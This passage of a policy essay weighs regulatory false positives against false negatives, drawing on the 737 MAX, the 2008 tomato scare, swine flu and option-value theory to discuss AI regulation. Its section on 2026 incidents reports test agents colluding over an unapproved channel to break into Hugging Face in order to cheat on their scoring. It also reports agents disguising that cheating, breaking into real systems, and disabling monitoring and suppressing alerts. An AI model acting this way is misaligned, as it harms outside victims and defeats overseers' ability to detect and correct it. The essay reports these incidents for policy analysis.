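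The FDA has since drafted guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the agency's decision to treat the starting estimate as information from before the study rather than as a subjective belief. This makes the base rate explicit, and Isakov and colleagues would have regulators also state the cost of each kind of error.

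### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. Nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond to such movements. The directive did not mention MCAS, which most pilots had never heard of.

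On 3 December the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed the software, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during its 30-year life, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. It expected a fix by July 2019, and Aerospace America reports that the FAA's head later told Congress the agency had believed the directive was enough until then. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people.

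Most of the 15 crashes in the FAA's estimate lay years or decades ahead, but the December decision on whether to ground the fleet depended on the risk over the next eight months. If an average of 400 aircraft flew during that time, they would log about 270 aircraft-years. The FAA assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If all of them flew for 30 years, its estimate implies one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years, or one per 4,800 aircraft-years if the fleet averaged half that size. On these assumptions, the chance of another crash before the fix was about 3 to 6 percent.

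With about 190 deaths per crash, that means five to 11 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is roughly $17,000 to $34,000 per aircraft per month, far less than an airline pays to lease a new jet. So an expected-cost calculation using the FAA's own figures could have favoured letting the MAX fly, at least if it counted only deaths.

The problem was the FAA's assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to react correctly. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the same failure, when FAA guidance allowed four, and had called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no record that Boeing had told the FAA about this. If ten crews in 100 would fail, the expected loss is ten times higher, between $170,000 and $340,000 per aircraft per month, excluding the wrecked aircraft and the damage to public trust.

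The first crash gave reason to doubt the estimate. The fleet then had about 240 aircraft and had been in service for 17 months, so it had flown for less than 350 aircraft-years. A crash that early would be surprising if the true rate were one in several thousand aircraft-years. The directive was supposed to have lowered the rate since then, but that again depended on how pilots would react. In February 2019 FAA officials were still describing the accident to members of Congress as a "one-off".

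The FAA also had options between grounding the fleet and issuing a short directive. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the directive did not explain MCAS or require training on it. Training would have cost much less than a grounding, even if it did not remove the danger.

Two days after the second MAX crash, China, Britain, Germany and other countries had already barred the aircraft from flying, but the FAA's acting head said there was still "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The agency was in effect requiring proof of danger, whereas a manufacturer must show that an aircraft is safe before it first carries passengers. The FAA grounded the MAX the next day, after Boeing showed officials how closely the two crashed flights resembled each other. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found, according to HSToday's summary,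 that the FAA had followed its own risk-assessment process but lacked data on how pilots react in abnormal situations. The inspector general recommended that the agency document how it decides whether to ground a fleet.

The MAX grounding lasted 20 months, as Senator Chuck Grassley noted in a letter to the FAA. It began with 387 aircraft in service worldwide, so it took more than 7,700 aircraft-months out of use, and it cost Boeing and the airlines billions of dollars. Most of this loss resulted from the aircraft's defects rather than from waiting. Grounding the MAX in December would have added about three months at most to its time out of service, and the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight would have survived.

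In this case visibility favoured inaction. Before the second crash, officials could estimate the risk of more deaths but could not identify who would die, while Boeing and the airlines knew exactly what a grounding would cost them and could tell the FAA. The pressure on officials therefore depends on who can be identified when they decide, and does not always push them towards caution.

The FAA acted faster in January 2024, after part of another MAX blew out over Portland, Oregon. It says it grounded 171 aircraft "within hours", and less than three weeks later it approved an inspection that would let them return to service. A short grounding costs far less than a long one, so much weaker evidence can justify it.

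### The tomato warning

In May 2008 health officials in New Mexico reported several infections with an uncommon strain of salmonella. Early interviews showed a statistical link with raw tomatoes, and in June the FDA warned the public against eating certain kinds. Investigators eventually found the strain in jalapeño and serrano peppers from Mexico. They never found a contaminated tomato, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts, although more than 1,400 people had fallen ill.

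Cooks often chop tomatoes and peppers together in fresh salsa, so many people who had eaten the peppers had eaten tomatoes too, and investigators couldn't easily separate the two foods. Asking more patients the same questions might not have solved this problem of discriminability. Tracing the suspect tomatoes was more informative, because the trails did not lead back to a common source.

The warning caused both kinds of error, because shoppers avoided safe tomatoes while the contaminated peppers stayed on sale. The FDA warned about jalapeños on 9 July and withdrew the tomato advice on 17 July, according to Growing Produce's *Lessons Learned From 2008 Food Safety Scare*. Fewer people heard the correction than the original warning. In a Rutgers University survey reported by Medical Xpress (2009), 93 percent of respondents knew that officials had suspected tomatoes, but only 68 percent knew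 about the peppers.

Estimates of the damage differ widely. During the outbreak, large growers told Smithsonian Magazine that it might cost the industry $100 million, and Growing Produce later put growers' losses at $150 million. Farm Progress' *Tomato growers determined to avoid another salmonella debacle* reports an estimate of up to $300 million for California alone, although nobody had implicated a California tomato. These industry figures can't all be right, since one state's loss can't exceed the whole country's.

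Growers' losses also overstate the cost to society, because when a shopper buys cucumbers instead of tomatoes, the money goes to another farmer. Crops that rot in the field are still a real loss, and so is the value of the tomatoes that people wanted but did not eat.

Unlike patients who miss out on a delayed drug, the growers knew who they were and could sue. One company, Seaside Farms, claimed about $15 million. The court rejected the claim because the law protects officials who use their judgment in such matters, and held that this protection was "essential" to the FDA's role in food safety (Penn State Food Safety, 2017). In 2013 another 17 growers filed claims for about $40 million, according to Food Safety News' *Tomato Growers Want Compensation for Losses in 2008 Outbreak*.

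The court's reasoning makes sense in error-cost terms. If the FDA had to pay for every false alarm but not for illnesses it failed to prevent, it would warn too late. Under the ruling, though, a few farmers bear the cost of a warning meant to protect everyone, and the agency has less financial reason to be accurate.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Single cases can't show whether regulators usually act too soon or too late. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged that only four were false alarms.

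They counted a case as a false positive only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose that risk. For each case they looked first at reviews by international scientific panels, then at reviews by national agencies, then at journal articles. The counts below come from the full list in Hansen and Tickner's later account, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

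| Verdict | Cases | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence indicates that the activity could do harm | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People raised a concern but regulators took no action | The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics considered one danger and ignored others | Nuclear power |
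| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could create another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false positive | 4 | The regulator acted and the risk was not real | Warning labels on saccharin |

The other three genuine cases were a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, the FDA's long reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a government decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

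The result is much less decisive than "four out of 88" sounds, because 32 cases are open. The open cases, real risks and genuine false positives total 64. False positives make up 6 percent of those 64 if all the open risks turn out to be real, and 56 percent if none do.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the criteria also classify unproven dangers as "real". For example, he says they treat a statistical association as proof of a cause, and a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as a measurement. If he is right, the true figure could be even higher than 56 percent. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false positives are rare.

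Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false positive also differs from the one in error-cost analysis. A risk can be real but so small that banning the activity does more harm than good. Hansen and Tickner would not count that ban as a false positive, because the danger existed. They also exclude trade-offs between risks, although a rule's harms include any new danger it creates. Their definition might leave out the tomato warning too, since it covers mandatory measures such as bans and labels but not public statements.

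The list also cannot support the review's claim that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". It comes from published complaints about overregulation, not from a sample of all regulatory decisions in which both kinds of error were counted. The review does show that many popular examples of needless regulation are weak. In 11 of them, regulators had not taken any action.

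### Risks without a track record

The error rates from these fields can't serve as estimates for a danger that has never occurred. Drug regulators can calculate a limit for pancreatic cancer because they know how many people die of it and have the results of many earlier trials. Without such data, a calculation depends largely on judgment, and changing one assumption can reverse the answer, as it does for the 737 MAX. Regulators can still look for the assumption that matters most and test it before a disaster happens, which in the Boeing case meant putting ordinary pilots in a simulator.

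The 1976 swine flu campaign is the closest of these cases to a one-off risk. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a virus that resembled the 1918 flu, which had killed at least 40 million people. President Gerald Ford said, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, but the epidemic never came.

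The decision was still a reasonable gamble on the information available, even though no epidemic came. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the $135 million was worth spending as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 7 percent.

The programme did cause harm, however. About one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Officials had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, by the time they suspended vaccination in December. Lawsuits and other expenses pushed the total cost above $200 million.

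One adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. That would have preserved option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. Some officials rejected the idea because they thought distribution would take too long once people began to fall ill. How useful it was to wait therefore depended on how quickly the country could act afterwards.

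These cases also give little support to the idea that harms correct themselves. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes, and flights stopped only after the second crash and government orders. False positives sometimes ended quickly, as the tomato warning did after about six weeks, but the FDA withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not approve irradiation for other foods, beginning with spices, until 1983. Aviation regulators, at least, corrected their mistake by learning from a crash that left the rest of the fleet intact, which would be impossible if the first accident destroyed everything the rules were meant to protect.

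## Does self-correction work for harms caused by AI?

Easterbrook expected new rivals to wear down a monopoly, but that depends on several conditions. In general, market forces can correct a harm if:

1. buyers notice it;
2. it falls on the buyers, not on other people;
3. buyers can leave;
4. a rival can gain by avoiding it;
5. the loss shrinks once buyers switch;
6. there is a later period in which all this can happen.

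Antitrust scholars argue mostly about whether customers can leave and whether rivals will enter, and the evidence that many cartels last for years bears on those two questions. They can usually assume that the other conditions for self-correction hold, because an overcharge falls on the customer and ends with the purchase. With AI, those other conditions often fail.

| Condition | Faulty AI product | Accident that hurts outsiders | Mass-casualty or unrecoverable event |
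|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers notice | Usually | Often not, since the product still works for them | Perhaps only when it is too late |
| Buyers bear the harm | Mostly | No | Only as members of the public |
| Buyers can leave | Usually | Yes, but they have little reason to | Leaving does not protect them |
| A rival gains by avoiding it | Yes | A little, through reputation | A careful rival may fall behind first |
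| The loss shrinks after switching | Yes | Only if the developer changes its practices | Not if the damage is permanent or copies have spread |
| There is a later period | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |

### A faulty product

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began posting its answers on Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers help one another. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) recounts that the forum banned these answers because they looked reliable but were often wrong. The forum noticed the harm, bore much of it and could ban the answers itself, so no court or agency had to step in.

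Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects competition to make developers fix frequent faults that annoy customers. Banks, for example, are slow to give important work to a model that invents facts, so a developer that solves this problem will win business. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, also reviews the economic theory of accidents and finds that legal liability generally adds less incentive for safety when the victims are customers, because buyers who know a product may hurt them will pay less for it.

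But buyers have to know about a harm before they can respond to it, and a chatbot can harm people who enjoy using it. At least eight American states are suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The states say the chatbot pretends to be agreeable and compassionate. If they are right, harmed users may feel well looked after and have no wish to leave, so customers would not correct this kind of harm by switching. Florida filed its case in June 2026 and wants up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the states' claims are true.

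### An accident that hurts outsiders

Kolt's main example of harm to outsiders is an AI tool that writes computer code. If the code has security flaws, the programmers who bought the tool bear some of the harm, but most of it falls on people who use the finished software. These users aren't customers of the tool's maker, so they can't take their business elsewhere. They may struggle to prove who was at fault, since the programmers should have checked the code, and each user may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit.

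A developer that bears only part of the harm it causes will take too few precautions, like Posner's company that paid for only 80 percent of its accidents. Suppose $5 million of testing would prevent a flaw that would cost a million people $50 each, or $50 million in total. If lawsuits, fines and lost sales pass only 5 percent of that harm back to the developer, the flaw would cost it $2.5 million. That is less than the price of the testing, so the developer skips it.

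Miller's *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a free-market economist, shows how self-correction gets harder as the victims become more scattered. The neighbours of a noisy bakery can bargain with the baker. A whole city can't bargain over the bakery's smoke, but its government can set limits. If the smoke harms the entire world, and the harm comes years later and is disputed by experts, even governments struggle to control it. Miller puts the danger of an uncontrollable AI in this last group.

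An accident with one identifiable victim is more like the case of the noisy bakery. The victim can go public, call the police or sue, so the developer may bear some of the cost even if no customer leaves.

### What happened after the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation of the agents' behaviour by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, used a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

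| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | Stopped the intrusion, repaired its systems and told the public and the police |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Admitted that its models were responsible |
| August | Fifteen states | Demanded more information from OpenAI |
| By 18 August | OpenAI | Paused parts of its training for two weeks and announced stricter safeguards |
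| Late August | METR and Redwood Research | Published their investigation |
| 16 November | California | Sued OpenAI |

The victim, Hugging Face, acted first, without knowing who was attacking it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. Hugging Face needed help quickly to analyse the attack, but the safeguards on leading commercial AI models blocked its requests. These were false positives, because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model instead, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

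OpenAI was much slower to notice the problem. Greenblatt, citing a later OpenAI presentation, notes that its agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May. The company identified itself as the source five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes executives pressing the company three days later to explain what had happened. OpenAI then promised a technical report.

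OpenAI announced substantial changes in August. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety, and its largest planned training runs of one type were still on hold afterwards. The company isolated its tests more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which it said would add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of training. Monitors must now raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. This rule accepts more false positives, but each one causes only a short pause.

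It is hard to say how much of this was a response to the break-in. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also found that another, unreleased model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy required a pause at that level. METR and Redwood Research did not examine whether the fixes would work, because their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour. Neither organisation took payment, and three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the report's opening, which beSpacific reposted as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

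The states acted even more slowly. Pennsylvania was one of 15 that demanded answers in August (City & State PA, 2026). California investigated and then sued, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, a legal claim that does not depend on whether any customer suffered. It wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from practices that the state considers risky. A penalty based on profits could be far larger than the damage at Hugging Face. Such a penalty would make sense if the same practices could easily have led to something worse, but it could also discourage useful research if the court misjudged the risk.

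Customers seem to have played little part in this. The break-in did not make ChatGPT worse for its users, and OpenAI kept working on its products during the pause. Customers also had no obviously safer competitor to switch to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's own models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had ignored signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. METR has recorded dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

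OpenAI's spokesperson responded to California's lawsuit by saying that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. This is a fair objection to singling out one company, but it also means that a worried customer would gain little by switching to another.

So harm to an outsider did lead to changes fairly quickly. OpenAI announced its new safeguards about six weeks after the attack began. But the damage was limited, and the victim was a technology company that could detect an intrusion and make it public. A hospital or a water company might have taken longer to notice. The problem may not be over. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, though this may have happened before the August changes.

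### A disaster that nobody can undo

If an AI system helps someone start a deadly epidemic, or escapes its developer's control and does damage on the same scale, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer. Customers can cancel their subscriptions, but that won't protect them or bring back the dead. The developer probably can't pay for the damage, and in the worst case no market will survive in which a safer product could replace the harmful one.

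Leaving is especially useless once a developer has released a model's weights. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) point out in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that Meta's Llama 2 is a file of about 140 gigabytes that takes a little over an hour to download. Users downloaded one older language model 38 million times in a single month. A developer that discovers a danger can delete its own copy and publish a warning, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Safeguards built into the model may not help much, since researchers spent only about $200 to remove those of a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train.

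A company can withdraw a model in minutes if the weights have stayed on its own servers. The damage from continued use is then easier to limit, provided somebody notices it in time and the model has not copied itself elsewhere.

### The case for dealing with problems as they appear

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer made the general case against regulating new technology in advance. He argued that people should be free to experiment unless someone can convincingly show that an invention will do serious harm, and that society can deal later with any problems that arise. On this view, waiting lets regulators target harms that have occurred instead of relying on predictions. It also holds that many predicted harms will never happen, and that rules written to prevent them would discourage useful work.

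Thierer's position is easier to defend than Easterbrook's. Easterbrook needed markets to wear down the harm by themselves, whereas Thierer can count any correction after the event, including lawsuits, product recalls and action by consumer protection agencies. The Hugging Face episode fits Thierer's account better, since the victim, the developer and the states all responded while customers did little.

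Courts may be able to hold AI developers liable for negligence without new AI laws. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat owner liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio. Most tugs didn't carry one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the case to show that following common practice is not a complete defence. A developer that skips a cheap and reasonable precaution could be negligent even if its competitors skip it too. Voluntary safety standards can help a court decide what is reasonable.

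Private businesses can also push AI developers to reduce risks before anyone is hurt. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe four ways: insurers charge more for risky behaviour, auditors check developers' claims, large buyers set conditions, and investors look for hidden risks. They compare this to commercial property, where owners replace their roofs to bring down high insurance premiums. Developers have a reason to cooperate, because uncertainty about risk is already discouraging large companies from using AI. Tomei and colleagues don't claim that these pressures are enough alone, and they want standard disclosures about AI systems so that insurers and investors can assess the risks.

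In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, because organisations take years to adopt even technology that works well. They recommend resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from unforeseen harms. For example, better email filters can stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. They worry that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would weaken defenders and leave society dependent on those companies' safeguards. Hugging Face's experience supports this concern, since an open model helped it when the restricted ones would not.

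Resilience raises the decision threshold because it reduces the damage from a false negative. If filters, backups and emergency services prevented 90 percent of that damage, a threshold of 0.1 percent would rise to about 1 percent. Resilience has this benefit even if market pressure doesn't make the developer more careful.

Slow adoption gives less protection than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so the harm came before any organisation had to decide whether to adopt them. Kierans and colleagues had warned in 2025 that the risks "emerge during development, not just adoption".

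Perhaps the most promising argument for later correction is that small accidents may come before large ones. If the same weakness causes both, fixing it after the small one could prevent a disaster that nobody would survive to correct. Trout similarly argues that efforts to prevent disasters insurers can cover should also reduce the risk of ones they can't. But this only works if the small accident happens first and people notice it. METR and Redwood Research found that the AI agents they studied tried many ways to make their cheating look legitimate, although the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. More capable agents might leave fewer traces of their cheating.

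### What insurers and courts can't cover

Insurance corrects behaviour only if an insurer is willing to cover the risk. Trout reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from invented facts or copyright violations. But insurers have begun to exclude AI. In late 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing new exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Trout thinks current policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. These categories include much of what people mean by an AI catastrophe.

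An insurance exclusion may make a developer more careful, because the developer has to pay for its own accidents. But it also means that no insurer will inspect the developer's safeguards or offer a discount for better ones, and it becomes a serious problem when the damage is more than the developer can pay.

Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover a single company for at most about $20 billion. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a precaution would lower its yearly probability from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. The precaution would save society an average of $1 billion a year. A developer that can lose no more than $20 billion would save only $20 million a year, so it won't spend $100 million on the precaution, even though society would gain ten times that amount.

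But $20 billion may be the wrong limit. A bankrupt company's owners lose its future profits as well as its current assets, and Trout discusses economic models in which this makes firms more careful. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025. If the owners stood to lose that much in the disaster, the same precaution would be worth $300 million a year to them, enough to justify paying for it. A more valuable company has more reason to be careful, but that incentive is still too weak when the possible damage far exceeds the company's value.

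Trout judged in 2025 that a sudden $20 billion bill could bankrupt many AI startups, possibly including OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown quickly since then, and Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts their combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July. Both could now survive a much larger accident, but neither could pay for one that killed millions of people.

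Since 1957 American law has handled the same gap in nuclear power by capping the industry's liability for a radiation accident at the amount of insurance available. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does nothing to limit the damage. They also think liability will be hard to assign in AI, because developers reveal so little about their testing and safety procedures that a court may not be able to tell what went wrong or whether the developer took reasonable care.

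### The race between developers

A developer with a lot to lose may still take the risk if it is more afraid of falling behind. Miller argues that competition could keep companies building a dangerous AI even if everyone involved knew the danger and would give up a lot of money to reduce it. A company that slows down expects a rival to overtake it, and an employee who refuses the work expects to be replaced.

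Suppose two developers can each wait a year to make their models safer. Each developer that waits reduces both companies' expected losses by $3 billion. If only one waits, it loses $5 billion of business to the other. The table shows each company's gain or loss in billions of dollars, with the first developer's result first.

| | Second developer waits | Second developer races |
|---|---|---|
| First developer waits | +6, +6 | −2, +8 |
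| First developer races | +8, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each company is better off racing whatever the other does, so both race and gain nothing, although each would have gained $6 billion if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. But if a developer that waited alone lost only $2 billion of business, each would do better by waiting whatever the other did. Miller and people who trust competition disagree mainly about which of these situations AI developers are in.

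Kolt argues that developers gain so much from moving first that they neglect safety, and that users often can't judge whether a model is safe and so won't pay extra for safety. Trout agrees, at least about rare disasters, and suggests that startups fear running out of money more than an unlikely lawsuit. He cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous abilities, and a survey in which 70 percent of AI researchers wanted safety research to get higher priority. These are reasonable grounds for suspecting competition, but the researchers might want more safety research even if something else caused the shortfall.

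OpenAI's pause counts against the simplest version of the argument, because the company delayed some of its work and accepted higher costs while its rivals carried on. But the pause was partial, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the announcement to call for "tools for coordinating this sort of pacing across labs and across countries". OpenAI would have less need for such tools if it expected to gain from pausing on its own.

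### Would regulators do better?

If markets don't correct a harm, it doesn't follow that a government will. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz objected to what he called the "nirvana" approach, which compares real markets with an ideal government. Kolt comes close to this when he concludes from the market's failure that the case for intervention is clearly strong. His own survey of American and European proposals found that they mostly overlooked large-scale risks from AI. The survey predates the final version of the EU's AI Act, but it shows that regulators can miss the same dangers as the companies.

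Miller thinks AI will probably kill everyone if markets are left to themselves, but he has little more confidence in politicians. Voters rarely punish politicians for problems that appear decades later, and no single government can control a worldwide industry. He suggests letting the leading AI companies agree among themselves to slow down, though he admits this could make them dangerously powerful. Such an agreement would closely resemble the cartels that even Easterbrook wanted to ban, except that it might make society safer.

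Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue more directly for regulation. They argue that AI's future benefits are just as uncertain as its predicted harms, which sceptics doubt because of that uncertainty. They want officials to review AI systems during development and before release, partly because controlling every later use would be impractical. They also expect these reviews to catch harms that nobody has predicted.

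Equal uncertainty weakens the case for assuming a new model is beneficial, but officials may still be unable to identify the harmful ones. Reviewers may not test for a danger they haven't thought of, and those who reject anything unfamiliar will block many useful models. How well advance review works depends on how good the tests are, whoever runs them.

A regulator has some powers that customers lack. It can act for people who never bought the product, and it can order every developer in its territory to take the same precaution, so that none loses business by being careful. Most importantly, it can act before a release. Once people have downloaded the weights, an order to halt the model does little more to stop its use than customers cancelling their subscriptions.

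The events of 2026 don't show that governments use these powers well. Hugging Face discovered the July break-in, and the states acted only after the companies had made it public. State attorneys general mostly enforce the law after something has gone wrong, so this is weak evidence about what an agency with inspectors inside the companies would have found. The federal government forced one developer to withdraw its models in June, but whether that prevented any harm is disputed.

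Governments can also try to repair the market. Trout proposes a legal requirement that leading developers buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a specialised insurer that they own jointly. This insurer would lose money from a disaster at any of them and would have no stake in which one had the best-selling model, so it would have a reason to insist on precautions that a single developer might skip. Trout's employer could benefit from a larger market for AI insurance. He acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes set prices too low to win customers, or helped clients avoid blame without making them safer. An insurer would also have to price an event that has never happened, using the same uncertain evidence as a regulator.

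## What changes when the harm cannot be undone?

The threshold formula assumes that a regulator decides only once whether to halt a model. In practice, the regulator can later release a halted model or halt a running one, unless the first decision has made that impossible. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, starting with decisions about dams and wilderness.

### The price of giving up a choice

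In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a government should develop natural land if it can't restore the land and doesn't yet know how much people will value it. They concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict development somewhat. Fisher restated the argument with just two periods in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997).

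Suppose a government can build a dam in a valley now or decide in ten years. After those ten years, the dam would be worth 60. The untouched valley will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and the government will know which by then. If it ignores the coming information, it compares 60 for the dam with an average of 50 for the valley and sees no reason to wait. But a government that waits can keep the valley if it is worth 100 and build the dam if it isn't, which gives an average of (100 + 60) ÷ 2 = 80. The extra 20 is the option value. Building now is right only if having the dam for the first ten years is worth more than 20.

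In general terms:

Option value = expected value of the better choice once the facts are known − value of the choice that looks better today

This can't be negative, because a government that learns something useless can still do what it would have done anyway. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher shows that the formula is equivalent to one that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for firms deciding when to build a factory. In both, postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn something in the meantime.

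Building the dam is an all-or-nothing decision. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a harder case, in which people choose how much of a potentially toxic substance to use and the damage depends on the total they have used. Greenhouse gases are one example. They asked whether people should use less now if scientists will soon know more about the danger.

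Irreversibility clearly favours using less, because people can't take back what they have released, and a smaller stock leaves them better able to respond to bad news. But better information also makes the future richer on average, since people can use more of the substance if it proves safe and less if it doesn't. A richer future weakens the case for sacrifice today. The future also becomes less predictable, because it depends on what the scientists find, which gives cautious people a reason to hold back.

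Which of the last two effects is stronger depends on people's attitude to risk. Gollier and colleagues found that, for several common types of risk, expected learning reduces early use if "prudence" (how strongly people save against an uncertain future) is more than twice their risk aversion. In the standard model with consumption c and a risk-aversion coefficient γ, risk aversion is γ ÷ c and prudence is (γ + 1) ÷ c, so the condition is γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may well fail.

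In their simulation with γ at 0.5, the prospect of better information cut early use from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not remove the stock. With γ at 2, the same prospect increased early use when people could remove the stock, and could raise or lower it when they could not. Expected scientific progress is therefore not always a reason for caution. Publishing a model's weights resembles building the dam because it can't be done partially or undone, while the gradual spread of AI through an economy is more like the accumulating substance.

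### Which step is the irreversible one?

Supporters and opponents of AI regulation each say that the other side's policy is the one that can't be reversed.

In 2025, the International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, sent the White House's science office its *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*. The comments recommend relying on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products while the government gathers evidence, which would preserve the "option value" of waiting before imposing "irreversible regulatory costs". Like Easterbrook, the think tank argues that markets remove failed products but not bad rules. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* likewise compares regulating to a firm's decision to invest, since both are partly irreversible and can be delayed.

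*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though nobody knows how likely it is, because the consequences of acting late may be irreversible. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) makes a more economic argument. It says that regulators who face an irreversible harm, and don't know how large or likely it is, should pay something now to keep the option of preventing it later. This is a much weaker demand than banning whatever might be dangerous.

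The theory allows both claims. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that a policy's costs can also be irreversible, as when a firm has to buy equipment that has no other use. Gollier and colleagues cite a model by the economist Charles Kolstad in which pollution controls are hard to cut back once they exist, so expecting to learn more is a reason to control less at first.

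Some of the dispute comes from using "irreversible" in two senses. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time doesn't run backwards, and separates two more useful meanings, the loss of flexibility and the loss of something unique. If a patient dies during a year-long halt for want of a drug that the model would have helped to find, that death is irreversible and counts against the halt. But the halt itself leaves the government free to release the model next year, and option value concerns only that freedom.

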